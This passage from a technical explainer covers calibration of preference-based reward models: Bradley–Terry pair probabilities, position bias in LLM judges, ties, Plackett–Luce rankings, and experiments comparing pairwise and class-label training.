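With temperature scaling, the pair probability becomes σ(m/T). Reversing the pair changes the sign of m/T, so the probabilities for the two orders still add up to 1. Platt scaling, a common method for ordinary two-class models, fits a slope a and an intercept b and gives σ(am + b). The reversed pair has probability σ(−am + b). Two values of σ add up to 1 only if their inputs are opposites, so these two probabilities add up to 1 only if −am + b = −(am + b), which means b = 0.

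Suppose A has a 70% chance of beating B, a margin of 0.85. If a developer keeps the slope at 1 but adds an intercept of 0.5, A's chance rises to 79% when it comes first. When B comes first, B's chance is 41%, so the two probabilities add up to 121% instead of 100%. If the two responses were identical, the first would have a 62% chance of winning instead of 50%.

Platt scaling fails on winner-first data because every label is 1, so the fit keeps improving as the intercept b grows and every probability approaches 1. On data with each pair in both orders, the best value of b is exactly zero, so the intercept is unnecessary. Temperature scaling works on either kind of data if the developer chooses T by minimising the log loss, which doesn't depend on the order. More flexible corrections are also possible if the probabilities they assign to m and −m sum to 1.

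A similar restriction applies to graded preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on ratings of how much better one response is than the other, using thresholds that divide the margin into grades. Requiring the thresholds to be symmetric around zero halves the number to fit. The paper suggests that asymmetric thresholds might capture psychological effects such as loss aversion, but in its experiments the symmetric version often did better. This is expected if the order of the responses is random and doesn't influence the annotators, because the true grades are then symmetric and the additional thresholds can only fit noise.

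### Position bias in models that read both responses

Some reward models read both responses in one prompt before choosing between them, as do general-purpose language models used as judges. Unlike a model that scores each response separately, such a model may give response A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first and only 50% when A comes second.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured the effect by testing several of these models with the responses in both orders. On PPE-IFEval, a test of how well a model judges whether responses follow instructions, the reward model RRM-7B chose the better response in 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other. When the order was random for each pair, its accuracy was 51.0%, little better than guessing. In each order, most of the better responses must have been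 in the same position, because otherwise a preference for one position would have helped as often as it hurt.

RRM-7B varied the most. Two versions of another model, RM-R1-7B, varied by up to 11.9 points across the six tests, and Rubric-ARM, the model the paper introduces, varied by at most 1.8. Rubric-ARM's developers also randomise the order of the responses when using it to provide training rewards.

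Language models acting as judges are often inconsistent as well. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, tested eight of them by showing each pair of responses in both orders. A consistent judge would choose the same response both times or declare a tie both times. On average, 31.4% of the verdicts failed this test, and the best judge failed it 24.4% of the time. These figures include random inconsistency as well as position bias, since a judge that favours neither position but answers partly at random would also fail.

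To separate position bias from preference, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, add a term to the margin that changes sign when the responses change places. If b is the judge's bias towards the first position, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

m + b when A comes first, and m − b when A comes second.

The average of the two log-odds is the margin m, and half their difference is b. Suppose a judge chooses A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and 0.55 when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20, so m is 0.79, b is 0.59 and the corrected pair probability is 0.69. With only one order, a developer could not tell how much of the 1.39 was preference and how much was position. Unlike the intercept in Platt scaling, b describes the judge, and the developer removes it before calculating the pair probability.

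The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the responses are similar in quality. A constant b would produce this pattern. If b is 0.59 and the responses are equally good, the judge chooses A with probability 0.64 in one order and 0.36 in the other. If A is much better, with a margin of 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97. Position bias therefore changes the probabilities most on pairs where a calibrated model should have low confidence.

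A developer can also run the model once in each order and average the two predictions for A. If p₁ is A's probability when A comes first and p₂ is B's probability when B comes first, then the average, (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2, is a pair probability that satisfies antisymmetry. A judge that always gives the first response a probability of 0.9 appears confident in either order, but its average is 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference between the responses.

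### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for ties, where a judge finds two responses equally good. Developers can discard ties, ask judges to choose anyway, or add ties to the model as a possible outcome. Shen and colleagues removed ties from one of their datasets, which came from a website where users compare chatbots.

These choices change the meaning of the pair probability. Suppose 45 judges prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Discarding the ties gives A 45 wins out of 60, a share of 0.75. If the 40 undecided judges had to choose and picked at random, A would have about 65 wins out of 100, a share of 0.65. A model calibrated on one kind of data would be wrong by 0.10 on the other, even though the judges' opinions were the same. Discarding ties also removes many of the closest pairs from the test set, so the ECE gives little information about them.

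Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how many judges were undecided. If 60% of the recorded choices are for A, the judges may have split 60–40 with no ties, or half may have been undecided while the rest split 30–20. Any tie rate below 100% is consistent with the same data. A pair probability near 0.5 could therefore mean that judges disagree strongly or that most of them see no difference.

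If judges are allowed to report ties, a developer can model them with a formula that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning are

softmax(m/2, τ, −m/2),

where a larger τ makes a tie more likely. A margin of 1.10 and a τ of 0.43 reproduce the 45, 40 and 15 judges in the example. The odds of A over B are 3 to 1 whatever the value of τ. LLMAdBench fits a model of this type to its human judgements.

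If ties are allowed, a pair has three mutually exclusive labels, like a photograph in the animal classifier example. Confidence is then the largest of the three probabilities and can be as low as one third. But swapping the two responses still swaps the probabilities of A and B and leaves the tie probability unchanged, a symmetry that the labels cat, dog and rabbit don't have.

Some ties in data labelled by language models come from position bias. *WARP* (2026) had five language models judge pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict depended on the order. It treats a higher tie rate as a sign of stronger position bias. When the judges did pick a winner, they agreed on it 85–100% of the time, but this figure leaves out the pairs on which they were least consistent. A reward model tested only on the remaining pairs would probably look more accurate than it is on all pairs.

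## Choosing the best of several responses

Suppose a judge picks the best of three responses to the same prompt. Exactly one response wins, just as a photograph in the earlier example shows exactly one of a cat, a dog or a rabbit. Predicting the judge's choice is therefore a multiclass problem whose classes are the candidate responses. The reward model doesn't need to change, because a developer can apply a softmax to its three scores.

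These classes exist only for one set of responses, unlike a class such as "cat", which means the same thing for every photograph. If the language model writes a fourth response, the problem gains a fourth class. The label "first response" has no meaning beyond a single prompt, so shuffling the responses should only shuffle the probabilities. A reward model satisfies this condition because it scores each response separately.

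### Top-1 probabilities and the Plackett–Luce model

Pair probabilities alone don't determine how often judges would pick each response from the whole set. The missing assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one response over another stay the same whatever other responses are available. In the earlier example, A, B and C had strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for A over C. If these odds also hold when a judge sees all three, the chances of being picked are in the ratio 4:2:1. They must add up to 1, so they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. In terms of the scores,

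P(i is best) / P(j is best) = e^(r_i − r_j), and therefore P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j).

This formula is the softmax, and its output is the top-1 probability. It also follows from the earlier model of judges with personal biases if the biases are independent Gumbel variables with the same spread.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The ranking A, B, C then has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

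Multiplying pair probabilities gives a different answer. A beats B with probability 0.667 and C with probability 0.8, which suggests a 53.3% chance of beating both, whereas its top-1 probability is 57.1%. The same multiplication gives 22.2% for B and 6.7% for C, so the three figures add up to only 82.2%. In the remaining 17.8% of cases, separate judgements would form a circle in which each response wins once, which cannot happen when a judge picks one response from three.

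Confidence also depends on the size of the set. The model's confidence in A is 0.8 against C, 0.667 against B and 0.571 against both. If the set contained A and fifteen responses that each had a strength of 1, A would have an 80% chance of beating any one of them in a pair but only a 4/19, or 21%, chance of being the judge's pick from the whole set. So a confidence threshold that a developer chose for pairs has no fixed meaning for larger sets.

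### Training on choices and rankings

One of the first projects to train language models on human preferences used choices of this kind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four responses to each prompt and asked for the best. They trained the reward model with the loss

loss = −log [e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))],

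which is the cross-entropy loss of a four-label classifier. They used four options because a labeller then reads the prompt once for a choice among four. In an earlier version, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently and their ratings drifted as the language model changed.

Two labellers picked the same response 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. This disagreement limits how confident a calibrated model can be. If a share p_i of labellers favours response i, two of them agree with probability Σ p_i², and the largest share cannot exceed the square root of that sum. On the story task, even a perfect model would match a randomly chosen labeller at most about 62% of the time (√0.38), so a calibrated model's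 average confidence can be no higher.

Later work generally trained on pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It reviews the procedure of Ziegler and colleagues, but with two answers per prompt, and mentions Plackett–Luce as an option for developers who have several ranked answers. Lambert gives the Bradley–Terry loss as the standard for reward models.

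Some of these pairs come from rankings. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, labellers ranked K responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four responses gives six pairs. For the ranking A, B, C, the split loss is −ln(0.667 × 0.667 × 0.8) = 1.03, and the Plackett–Luce loss is −ln(0.381) = 0.97. The split loss treats the three pairs as separate judgements, although a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C.

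Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked whether this shortcut gives the wrong reward model. They assumed that human rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when only the last layer of a network is trained. Under these assumptions, both losses recover the true weights as the number of rankings grows, but the Plackett–Luce loss gives estimates with smaller variance when there are many rankings.

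Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error with limited data is worse for the Plackett–Luce loss because it contains an additional factor of K², which they think probably reflects a loose proof. In the simple case where all K responses are equally good and each has its own score, the variance can be calculated exactly. Splitting rankings into pairs makes it about 4% higher than using the full ranking for three responses, 6% higher for four and 14% higher for nine, so splitting wastes little data when rankings are short and follow the model.

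### Building class probabilities from pairs

Statisticians have also worked in the other direction, building multiclass classifiers from pairwise ones. In "Classification by Pairwise Coupling" (1998), Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani trained a separate two-class classifier for every pair of labels. They then chose class probabilities p_i that brought p_i / (p_i + p_j) as close as possible to the pairwise classifiers' outputs. That ratio is the Bradley–Terry formula with class probabilities as the strengths.

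For labels such as cat, dog and rabbit, the formula is true by definition. The classifier for cats and dogs estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat, given that it shows one or the other. If the true probabilities are 0.67 for cat and 0.24 for dog, that conditional probability is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.24), or about 0.74. The calculation doesn't use the probability of rabbit. Errors may make the pairwise classifiers' estimates inconsistent with one another, but the true probabilities they are estimating are always consistent.

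Preference pairs don't guarantee that a judge's odds of choosing A over B would stay the same if C were available, because the judge compared A and B without C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is therefore an assumption about how people choose, and it can be false even if a reward model predicts every pair correctly.

### A hierarchy of calibration for rankings

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) sets out the relationships between calibration on pairs, on top choices and on full rankings. For three responses, a model that predicts rankings gives a probability to each of the six possible rankings. The model has full-ranking calibration if, among all cases with the same six predicted probabilities, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Pairwise calibration applies the same test to the predicted order of two responses. Top-k calibration applies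 it to the predicted first k places, so top-1 calibration concerns only the best response.

Thies and colleagues prove that full-ranking calibration implies both pairwise and top-k calibration. The probability that X beats Y is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that place X above Y. If the model's probabilities for those rankings are correct, their sum is too. The same argument applies to top-k calibration.

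The converse fails because errors in different rankings can cancel when summed. The first counterexample has three items, called X, Y and Z here, which people rank in all six orders equally often.

| Ranking | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.167 | 0.083 |
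| Z, Y, X | 0.167 | 0.333 |

X comes above Y in the first, second and fifth rows. The model's probabilities for these rows add up to 0.5 (0.333 + 0.083 + 0.083), which is also the true probability. The model's probabilities for the other two pairs match the true ones too, so it is calibrated on every pair, although all six of its ranking probabilities are wrong.

The model's top-1 probabilities are also wrong. X comes first in the first two rows, so its probability is 0.333 + 0.083 = 0.417. Z also gets 0.417 and Y gets 0.167, but the true probability is 0.333 for each. The model predicts that Y will usually finish in the middle. The pair totals don't show this because a middle place gives Y one win and one loss.

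Another of their counterexamples shows the reverse. All rankings of the same three items are equally likely, but the model gives a probability of one third to each of the rankings XYZ, YXZ and ZXY. It therefore gives each item the correct probability of coming first, one third. But it gives a probability of 0.667 to X beating Y, X beating Z and Y beating Z, when all three should be 0.5. Pairwise and top-1 calibration are therefore separate properties, so testing one cannot replace testing the other.

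The exception is a top list that covers the first m − 1 of m places. A model calibrated on that list is also calibrated on the full ranking, since only one item is left for the last place. With three responses, for example, top-2 calibration is enough to ensure calibration on the full ranking.

Thies and colleagues also define weaker versions that check one probability at a time. They illustrate the difference with weather forecasts for sun, rain and snow. The forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) both give rain a probability of 0.3. If the two forecasts are equally common, and it rains on 20% of the days with the first and 40% of the days with the second, it rains on 30% of days overall. The probability of rain then looks calibrated, even though it is wrong for each forecast. An ECE that pools top-1 probabilities can hide errors in the same way. On a single pair, checking one probability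 is equivalent to checking both, because one determines the other.

Testing full-ranking calibration directly soon becomes impractical as the number of responses grows. Four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have over 3.6 million, so most rankings have tiny probabilities and the gaps in the ECE shrink towards zero even for a poor model. Thies and colleagues recommend testing pairs first, then longer rankings. A model that fails on pairs cannot be calibrated on full rankings, but a model that passes still needs the later tests. In their label-ranking experiments, classifiers that were well calibrated on pairs produced poorly calibrated rankings when converted to a Plackett–Luce model.

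### Two near-identical responses

A reward model could not produce the X, Y, Z predictions in the table. Every pair has a probability of 0.5 only if all three scores are equal, and equal scores would give each response a top-1 probability of one third. But human choices need not follow the Plackett–Luce model, so a reward model can predict every pair correctly and still be wrong about how often people choose each response from the full set.

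Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and the language model writes two almost identical jokes, J₁ and J₂, and one serious toast, S. Half of the judges want a joke and half want something serious. All of them choose at random when deciding between J₁ and J₂.

| Response | Wins against each other response | Top-1 probability from softmax | Share of judges who pick it from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
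| J₁ | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| J₂ | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

The reward model gives all three responses the same score, which is correct for every pair. The softmax then gives each a probability of one third. But half of the judges want a serious toast and all choose S, while the other half split their choices between the two jokes. Adding near-identical jokes makes the error larger. With nine of them and S, the softmax gives S a probability of 0.1, though half of the judges would still choose it.

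Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails here. When judges see only J₁ and S, the odds of S over J₁ are 1 to 1. Adding J₂ changes them to 2 to 1, because J₂ takes choices from J₁ and none from S. The softmax keeps the odds at 1 to 1, since the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the two scores. The judges' biases, which are the noise here, are not independent across responses, because a judge who likes J₁ more than the average judge does will also like J₂ more. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after a version in which a second bus line differs from the first only in colour.

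Sets of responses to one prompt often come from a single language model, so some may be near-duplicates. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, two continuations of the same story opened with the same nine words. They also noted that comparisons between similar outputs played a large role in their training and have no clear right answer.

Changing the training data shifts the error but does not remove it. Suppose a developer collects many judgements of the three toasts and fits one score to each.

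| Training data and loss | Strengths of J₁, J₂ and S | S beats J₁ | S is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual choices | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pairs, or rankings split into pairs | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Best-of-three choices, softmax loss | 1, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce loss | 1, 1, 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

No single set of scores can match both the judges' pairwise preferences and their choices among all three responses. Training on pairs matches the preferences, training on choices matches the choices, and training on full rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss matches neither. That loss treats each ranking as two successive choices. S wins the first choice more often than equal scores would predict, but the judges who want a joke then choose the remaining joke over S, which pulls its score down. Zhu and colleagues showed that splitting rankings into pairs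 leads in the long run to the same reward model as training on the full rankings, but their result doesn't apply here because the judges don't follow the Plackett–Luce model.

A calibration test might miss the problem. A model that gives each toast a probability of one third has an ECE of zero, like the classifier that gave every animal one third. The error becomes visible when opinion is uneven. Suppose 55% of judges want a joke and 45% want a serious toast. The pair probabilities are still correct, at 0.55 for either joke over S. But the softmax gives 0.355 to each joke and 0.290 to S, while judges pick each joke 27.5% of the time and S 45%. If the two predicted values fall in separate bins, the ECE on these sets is 0.11 for the top-1 probabilities and zero for the pair probabilities.

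Whether this error matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling would return one of the jokes, although judges who saw all three toasts would pick S most often. The joke is still a reasonable choice, because the user sees only one toast and 55% of users would prefer a joke to S. But it would be wrong to report 0.355 as the probability that a judge would pick that joke from the set.

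## Experiments that replace the pairwise loss with class labels

Developers can train a reward model without the Bradley–Terry loss by giving each response a class label, such as "winner" or "loser", or "good", "normal" or "bad". Several research groups have compared this approach with pairwise training. Most measured how well the model picks good responses, and only a few looked at its confidence.

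### Win/lose classifiers in over 12,000 training runs

Sun and colleagues tested whether a win/lose classifier, which learns how often a response wins rather than its chance against a particular opponent, could replace Bradley–Terry. Their case for it starts with a bound on errors. If the classifier labels the winner of a pair as a winner and the loser as a loser, the winner's logit is above 0 and the loser's is below 0, so the logits put the pair in the right order. The classifier can therefore misorder a pair only if it mislabels at least one of the two responses:

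share of pairs misordered ≤ share of winners mislabelled + share of losers mislabelled.

Sun and colleagues state this bound in terms of agreement instead of error. An upper limit on agreement would not help a developer, so the reading above is the useful one.

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the classifier labels A a winner and C a loser, which is wrong for 8 of A's comparisons and 8 of C's. B wins half of its comparisons, so either label for B is wrong 15 times. These errors add up to a bound of 31 out of 45 comparisons, or 69%, whereas the order A, B, C conflicts with 13 of them, or 29%. The bound also applies only to the order of the responses, so a classifier could satisfy it and still give poor pair probabilities.

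Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true utilities. Simulated judges compared responses using the earlier noise formula, in which a larger β makes judges more reliable. Across six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, the share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 5%. The responses came from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and the training sets ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues also tested several ways of choosing pairs and ran each setting with five random seeds, for a total of over 12,000 runs.

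One experiment compared a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a similar network trained as a win/lose classifier, and a win/lose classifier built from decision trees. Each reward model chose one of 500 responses to every test prompt, and its score was how much those choices improved true utility over the base model.

The classifiers generally chose better responses, and their results fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With β fixed at 1, the classifiers led at every training set size. The size of the lead is hard to state because Sun and colleagues publish most of these results as charts without numerical values. If the utilities of responses to the same prompt are roughly normally distributed, the published error rates imply that about 29% of labels are wrong at β = 1, so the main comparison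 used an error rate that favours the classifiers.

The simulated judges followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the classifiers' lead can't come from a failure of its assumptions. It may come from how each method handles limited, noisy data, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The standard set-up also suited the classifiers because both responses in a pair were random outputs of the same language model for the same prompt. Every response to that prompt therefore faced the same mix of opponents, so a better response had a higher expected win rate. This rules out the misordering that response D caused in the earlier example.

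The reward models were also simpler than most. Sun and colleagues trained them on fixed numerical summaries of each response, produced by a 2-billion-parameter language model, and used the same default settings throughout. Developers usually train the whole language model, and the losses might compare differently in that case.

These experiments don't show which method gives better pair probabilities. Sun and colleagues did not measure calibration, and any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order would select the same response out of 500. They argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, but that is a separate claim about how developers use the scores.

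Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. They prove that, under certain conditions, such pairs differ more in utility on average, which leads to fewer wrong labels. In the experiments, these comparisons improved the selected responses. The gain was large when the two responses to each prompt were the middle two of ten, and small when they were the best and the worst. With these comparisons, a win/lose classifier's output becomes a win rate against responses to all prompts. Simulated judges can make the comparisons easily because their scores share one scale, but people might find it much harder to say whether a recipe is better than a legal summary.

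### One class for every ranking

Thies and colleagues did measure calibration. Their experiments with one class per ranking used fixed lists of items, not responses from a language model. Of their two real-world datasets, *movies* has a ranking of the same 15 films for each viewer, and *political* has a ranking of six German parties for each survey respondent. Because the items never change, a multiclass classifier can treat every possible ranking as a class. Six parties have 720 possible rankings and 15 films have over a trillion, so the classifier gives separate scores only to rankings in the training data and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others.

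This ranking classifier's calibration ranged from good to poor across settings. Its probabilities for pairs of items were substantially wrong on both *movies* and *political*. It did best on four of the datasets that Thies and colleagues adapted from ordinary classification tasks, which had far more examples of each ranking.

| Dataset | Items | Examples | Different rankings | Examples per ranking |
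|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 15 | 602 | 260 | 2.3 |
| Political | 6 | 170 | 87 | 2.0 |
| Iris | 3 | 150 | 5 | 30 |
| Wine | 3 | 178 | 5 | 36 |
| Authorship | 4 | 841 | 17 | 49 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 846 | 18 | 47 |

The amount of data per class is a plausible reason for the difference. A classifier with separate classes for the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B has no built-in information that both place A above B, so it has to learn this from examples of each. The four adapted datasets are also easier because they contain no human disagreement to predict. Thies and colleagues created their rankings by sorting the class probabilities of a simple classifier, so the input features fully determine the ranking.

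Another method trained a separate two-class classifier for every pair of items, 15 for the parties and 105 for the films. These classifiers had the best calibration on pairs. Thies and colleagues then converted them to a Plackett–Luce model by fitting one score per item to their predictions, and this calibration was lost. Both versions used the same classifiers, so the conversion must be the cause. For the films, 14 independent scores have to reproduce 105 pair probabilities.

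The comparison between the pairwise classifiers and the ranking classifier is less clear. The pairwise classifiers were decision trees that Thies and colleagues recalibrated with Platt scaling, whereas the ranking classifier was a neural network for which they describe no such correction. Its worse calibration on pairs might therefore have little to do with using one class per ranking. A Plackett–Luce network trained directly on the rankings was also poorly calibrated on the two real-world datasets.

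### Reward models that predict quality classes

A reward model can use levels of quality as classes, because they keep the same meaning from one prompt to the next. It can't have a class for every ranking, because each prompt brings new responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a model with quality classes, the ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM). It takes one response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for the nine digits. The score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities.

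OPRM's output looks like a multiclass classifier's, but its training data are still preference pairs. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the preferred response receives a higher rating than the rejected one, if each rating is drawn independently. Suppose there were only three ratings, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the rejected one. The preferred response would then get the higher rating with probability

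0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63.

The rejected response would get the higher rating with probability 0.11, and the ratings would tie with probability 0.26. The two win probabilities therefore sum to 0.74 instead of 1, so the chosen response's 0.63 is not a pair probability as defined earlier. Leaving out the ties would give 0.85, and splitting them equally would give 0.76. A developer would have to choose one of these methods before comparing OPRM's confidence with that of a Bradley–Terry model.

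In a second version of OPRM, some training responses also have a label of good, normal or bad, and training moves their probability towards ratings 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. If the loss considered only these ranges, moving a good response from 7 to 9 would not lower the loss, even when the response was paired with a bad one. The method, called Region Flooding Tuning, therefore widens the ranges so that training continues to push the two responses' ratings apart.

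This version was tested on 100 responses that experts had judged to be of high quality and 100 of low quality. It generally scored the first group between 7 and 9 and the second between 1 and 3. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these could support a fixed threshold for accepting a response. But the experts had picked clear cases, and a threshold matters most for borderline responses.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trained a reward model without preference pairs. The data came from real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model used each user's next message to judge how satisfied the user was with the previous response. Removing unclear cases left about 186,000 responses, each labelled with one of four levels from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model learns three two-class problems, predicting the probability that satisfaction is above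 level 1, level 2 and level 3. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, which is the expected level.

Unlike a win/lose label, a satisfaction label for a response doesn't depend on what the response is compared with, but it records the user's reaction, which may not reflect the response's quality. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained a smaller model without this correction, its scores for refusals in general shifted. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was right and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where answering was right.

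### Ratings and comparisons with matched data

WildReward's largest model had mixed results against conventional reward models. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, compared with 93.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley–Terry model of similar size. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model is misled by length and style, WildReward scored 69.7% and the Skywork model 49.3%. The two models differ in training data and base model as well as loss, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

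A fair test needs ratings and preferences for the same responses. HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) collected preferences for pairs of responses that people had already rated for helpfulness. It used the ratings to train regression models, which predict the rating as a number, and the preferences to train Bradley–Terry models. The best model of each type performed about equally well on RewardBench, and the strongest model overall combined the two kinds of training. These results suggest that ratings and comparisons carry partly different information, and they give no clear reason to prefer one loss.

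OPRM's developers made a similar comparison. Replacing their own loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter language model lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across their benchmarks. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models for role-playing conversations. The table shows how often each model ordered a pair correctly and how often its highest-scoring response was a good one.

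| Training method | Pairs correct, role-play data | Top response good, role-play data | Pairs correct, mixed data | Top response good, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 48.6% | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin term | 71.0% | 49.3% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| OPRM | 71.3% | 49.4% | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 72.1% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 55.8% |

Without quality labels, OPRM ordered only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more pairs correctly than plain Bradley–Terry, and on the mixed data Bradley–Terry with a margin term did better. The test set had 500 questions, so a figure near 50% in the "top response" columns has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Testing every model on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the smaller gaps could still be chance. Adding quality labels gave the best results in every column, but plain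 Bradley–Terry did not receive this extra information, so the larger gains may come more from the labels than from the change of loss.

### Why the calibration figures are not comparable

The OPRM paper also reports ECE on RewardBench. It groups the nine ratings into three tiers (bad, normal and good) and compares the model's tier probabilities with labels verified by GPT-4o and human reviewers. The ECE was 10.62% for OPRM and 5.18% for the version with quality labels. The baseline had an ECE of 26.72%, but the paper identifies it only as Qwen-2.5-32B, the language model OPRM started from. The improvement therefore doesn't show that OPRM is better calibrated than a Bradley–Terry model.

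Training on quality labels made OPRM better at predicting tiers and slightly worse at predicting which response wins. Its accuracy in the calibration test, which appears to count correct tiers, rose from 81.04% to 90.90%, while its accuracy on the pairs in the same benchmark fell from 91.3% to 88.9%.

Peng and colleagues tested confidence on pairs from the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench. WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4, and the difference between two expected satisfaction levels is not a log-odds, so the Bradley–Terry formula can't be used directly to convert it into a pair probability. They therefore used half of the test pairs to fit a slope and an intercept that convert the difference into a confidence, and evaluated the result on the other half. Swapping the two responses should change a pair probability from p to 1 − p, but a nonzero intercept breaks this symmetry. A larger problem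 is that the test measures confidence after a correction fitted to the same benchmark, so a fair comparison would require the same correction for a Bradley–Terry model.

| Measure | What the model judges | Source of the confidence | Counts as correct when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair ECE, Bradley–Terry | Two responses | Margin, through σ | Judges choose the favoured response |
| Tier ECE, OPRM | One response | Probabilities of ratings 1–9, grouped | The response belongs to the predicted tier |
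| Calibration test, WildReward | Two responses | Score difference, rescaled on half the benchmark | The benchmark's chosen response has the higher score |

A model can have a low tier ECE and a high pair ECE. Suppose a model is certain, correctly, that both responses in every pair belong in the good tier, but rates one 9 and the other 7. Its tier ECE is zero, but its ratings imply that the higher-rated response always wins. If judges prefer that response only 60% of the time, the pair ECE is 0.40. A Bradley–Terry model that gave the same response a 60% chance of winning would have a pair ECE of zero, but a developer could not tell from its scores whether either response was good.

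## Why pairwise training becomes overconfident

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score margin over the other response grows, but it never reaches zero. At margins of 0, 2, 4 and 8, the loss is 0.693, 0.127, 0.018 and 0.0003. If judges have compared the same two responses many times with mixed results, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin, such as 0.85 for a 7–3 split. If the pair has been judged only once, there is no opposing label to limit the margin, so training keeps moving the predicted probability that the preferred response wins towards 1.

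The margin between the two scores grows more slowly as the model becomes more confident. If training adjusted only these scores, then once the margin was large, each doubling of the number of steps would add about 0.69 to it and halve the probability assigned to the rejected response.

Suppose judges would split 70–30 on every pair in a dataset, and a developer collects one judgement per pair. A second judge would agree with the first on 58% of the pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that had learned every label would be nearly certain about every pair.

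### Ford's condition

In 1957 Lester Ford gave the exact condition under which finite Bradley–Terry scores exist. No matter how the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If one group has won every comparison with the other, raising all its scores by the same amount widens the margins between the groups and lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimize it.

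*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a graph in which an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Finite scores exist, and are unique apart from a constant added to every score, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every item to every other item.

| Results | Group that never loses to the rest | Fitted scores |
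|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, A beats C, once each | A | Every margin grows without limit |
| A beats B 10–5, and both beat C 15–0 | A and B | A leads B by 0.69, and C falls without limit |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, once each | None | All three equal |
| A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5, A beats C 12–3 | None | 1.39, 0.69 and 0 |

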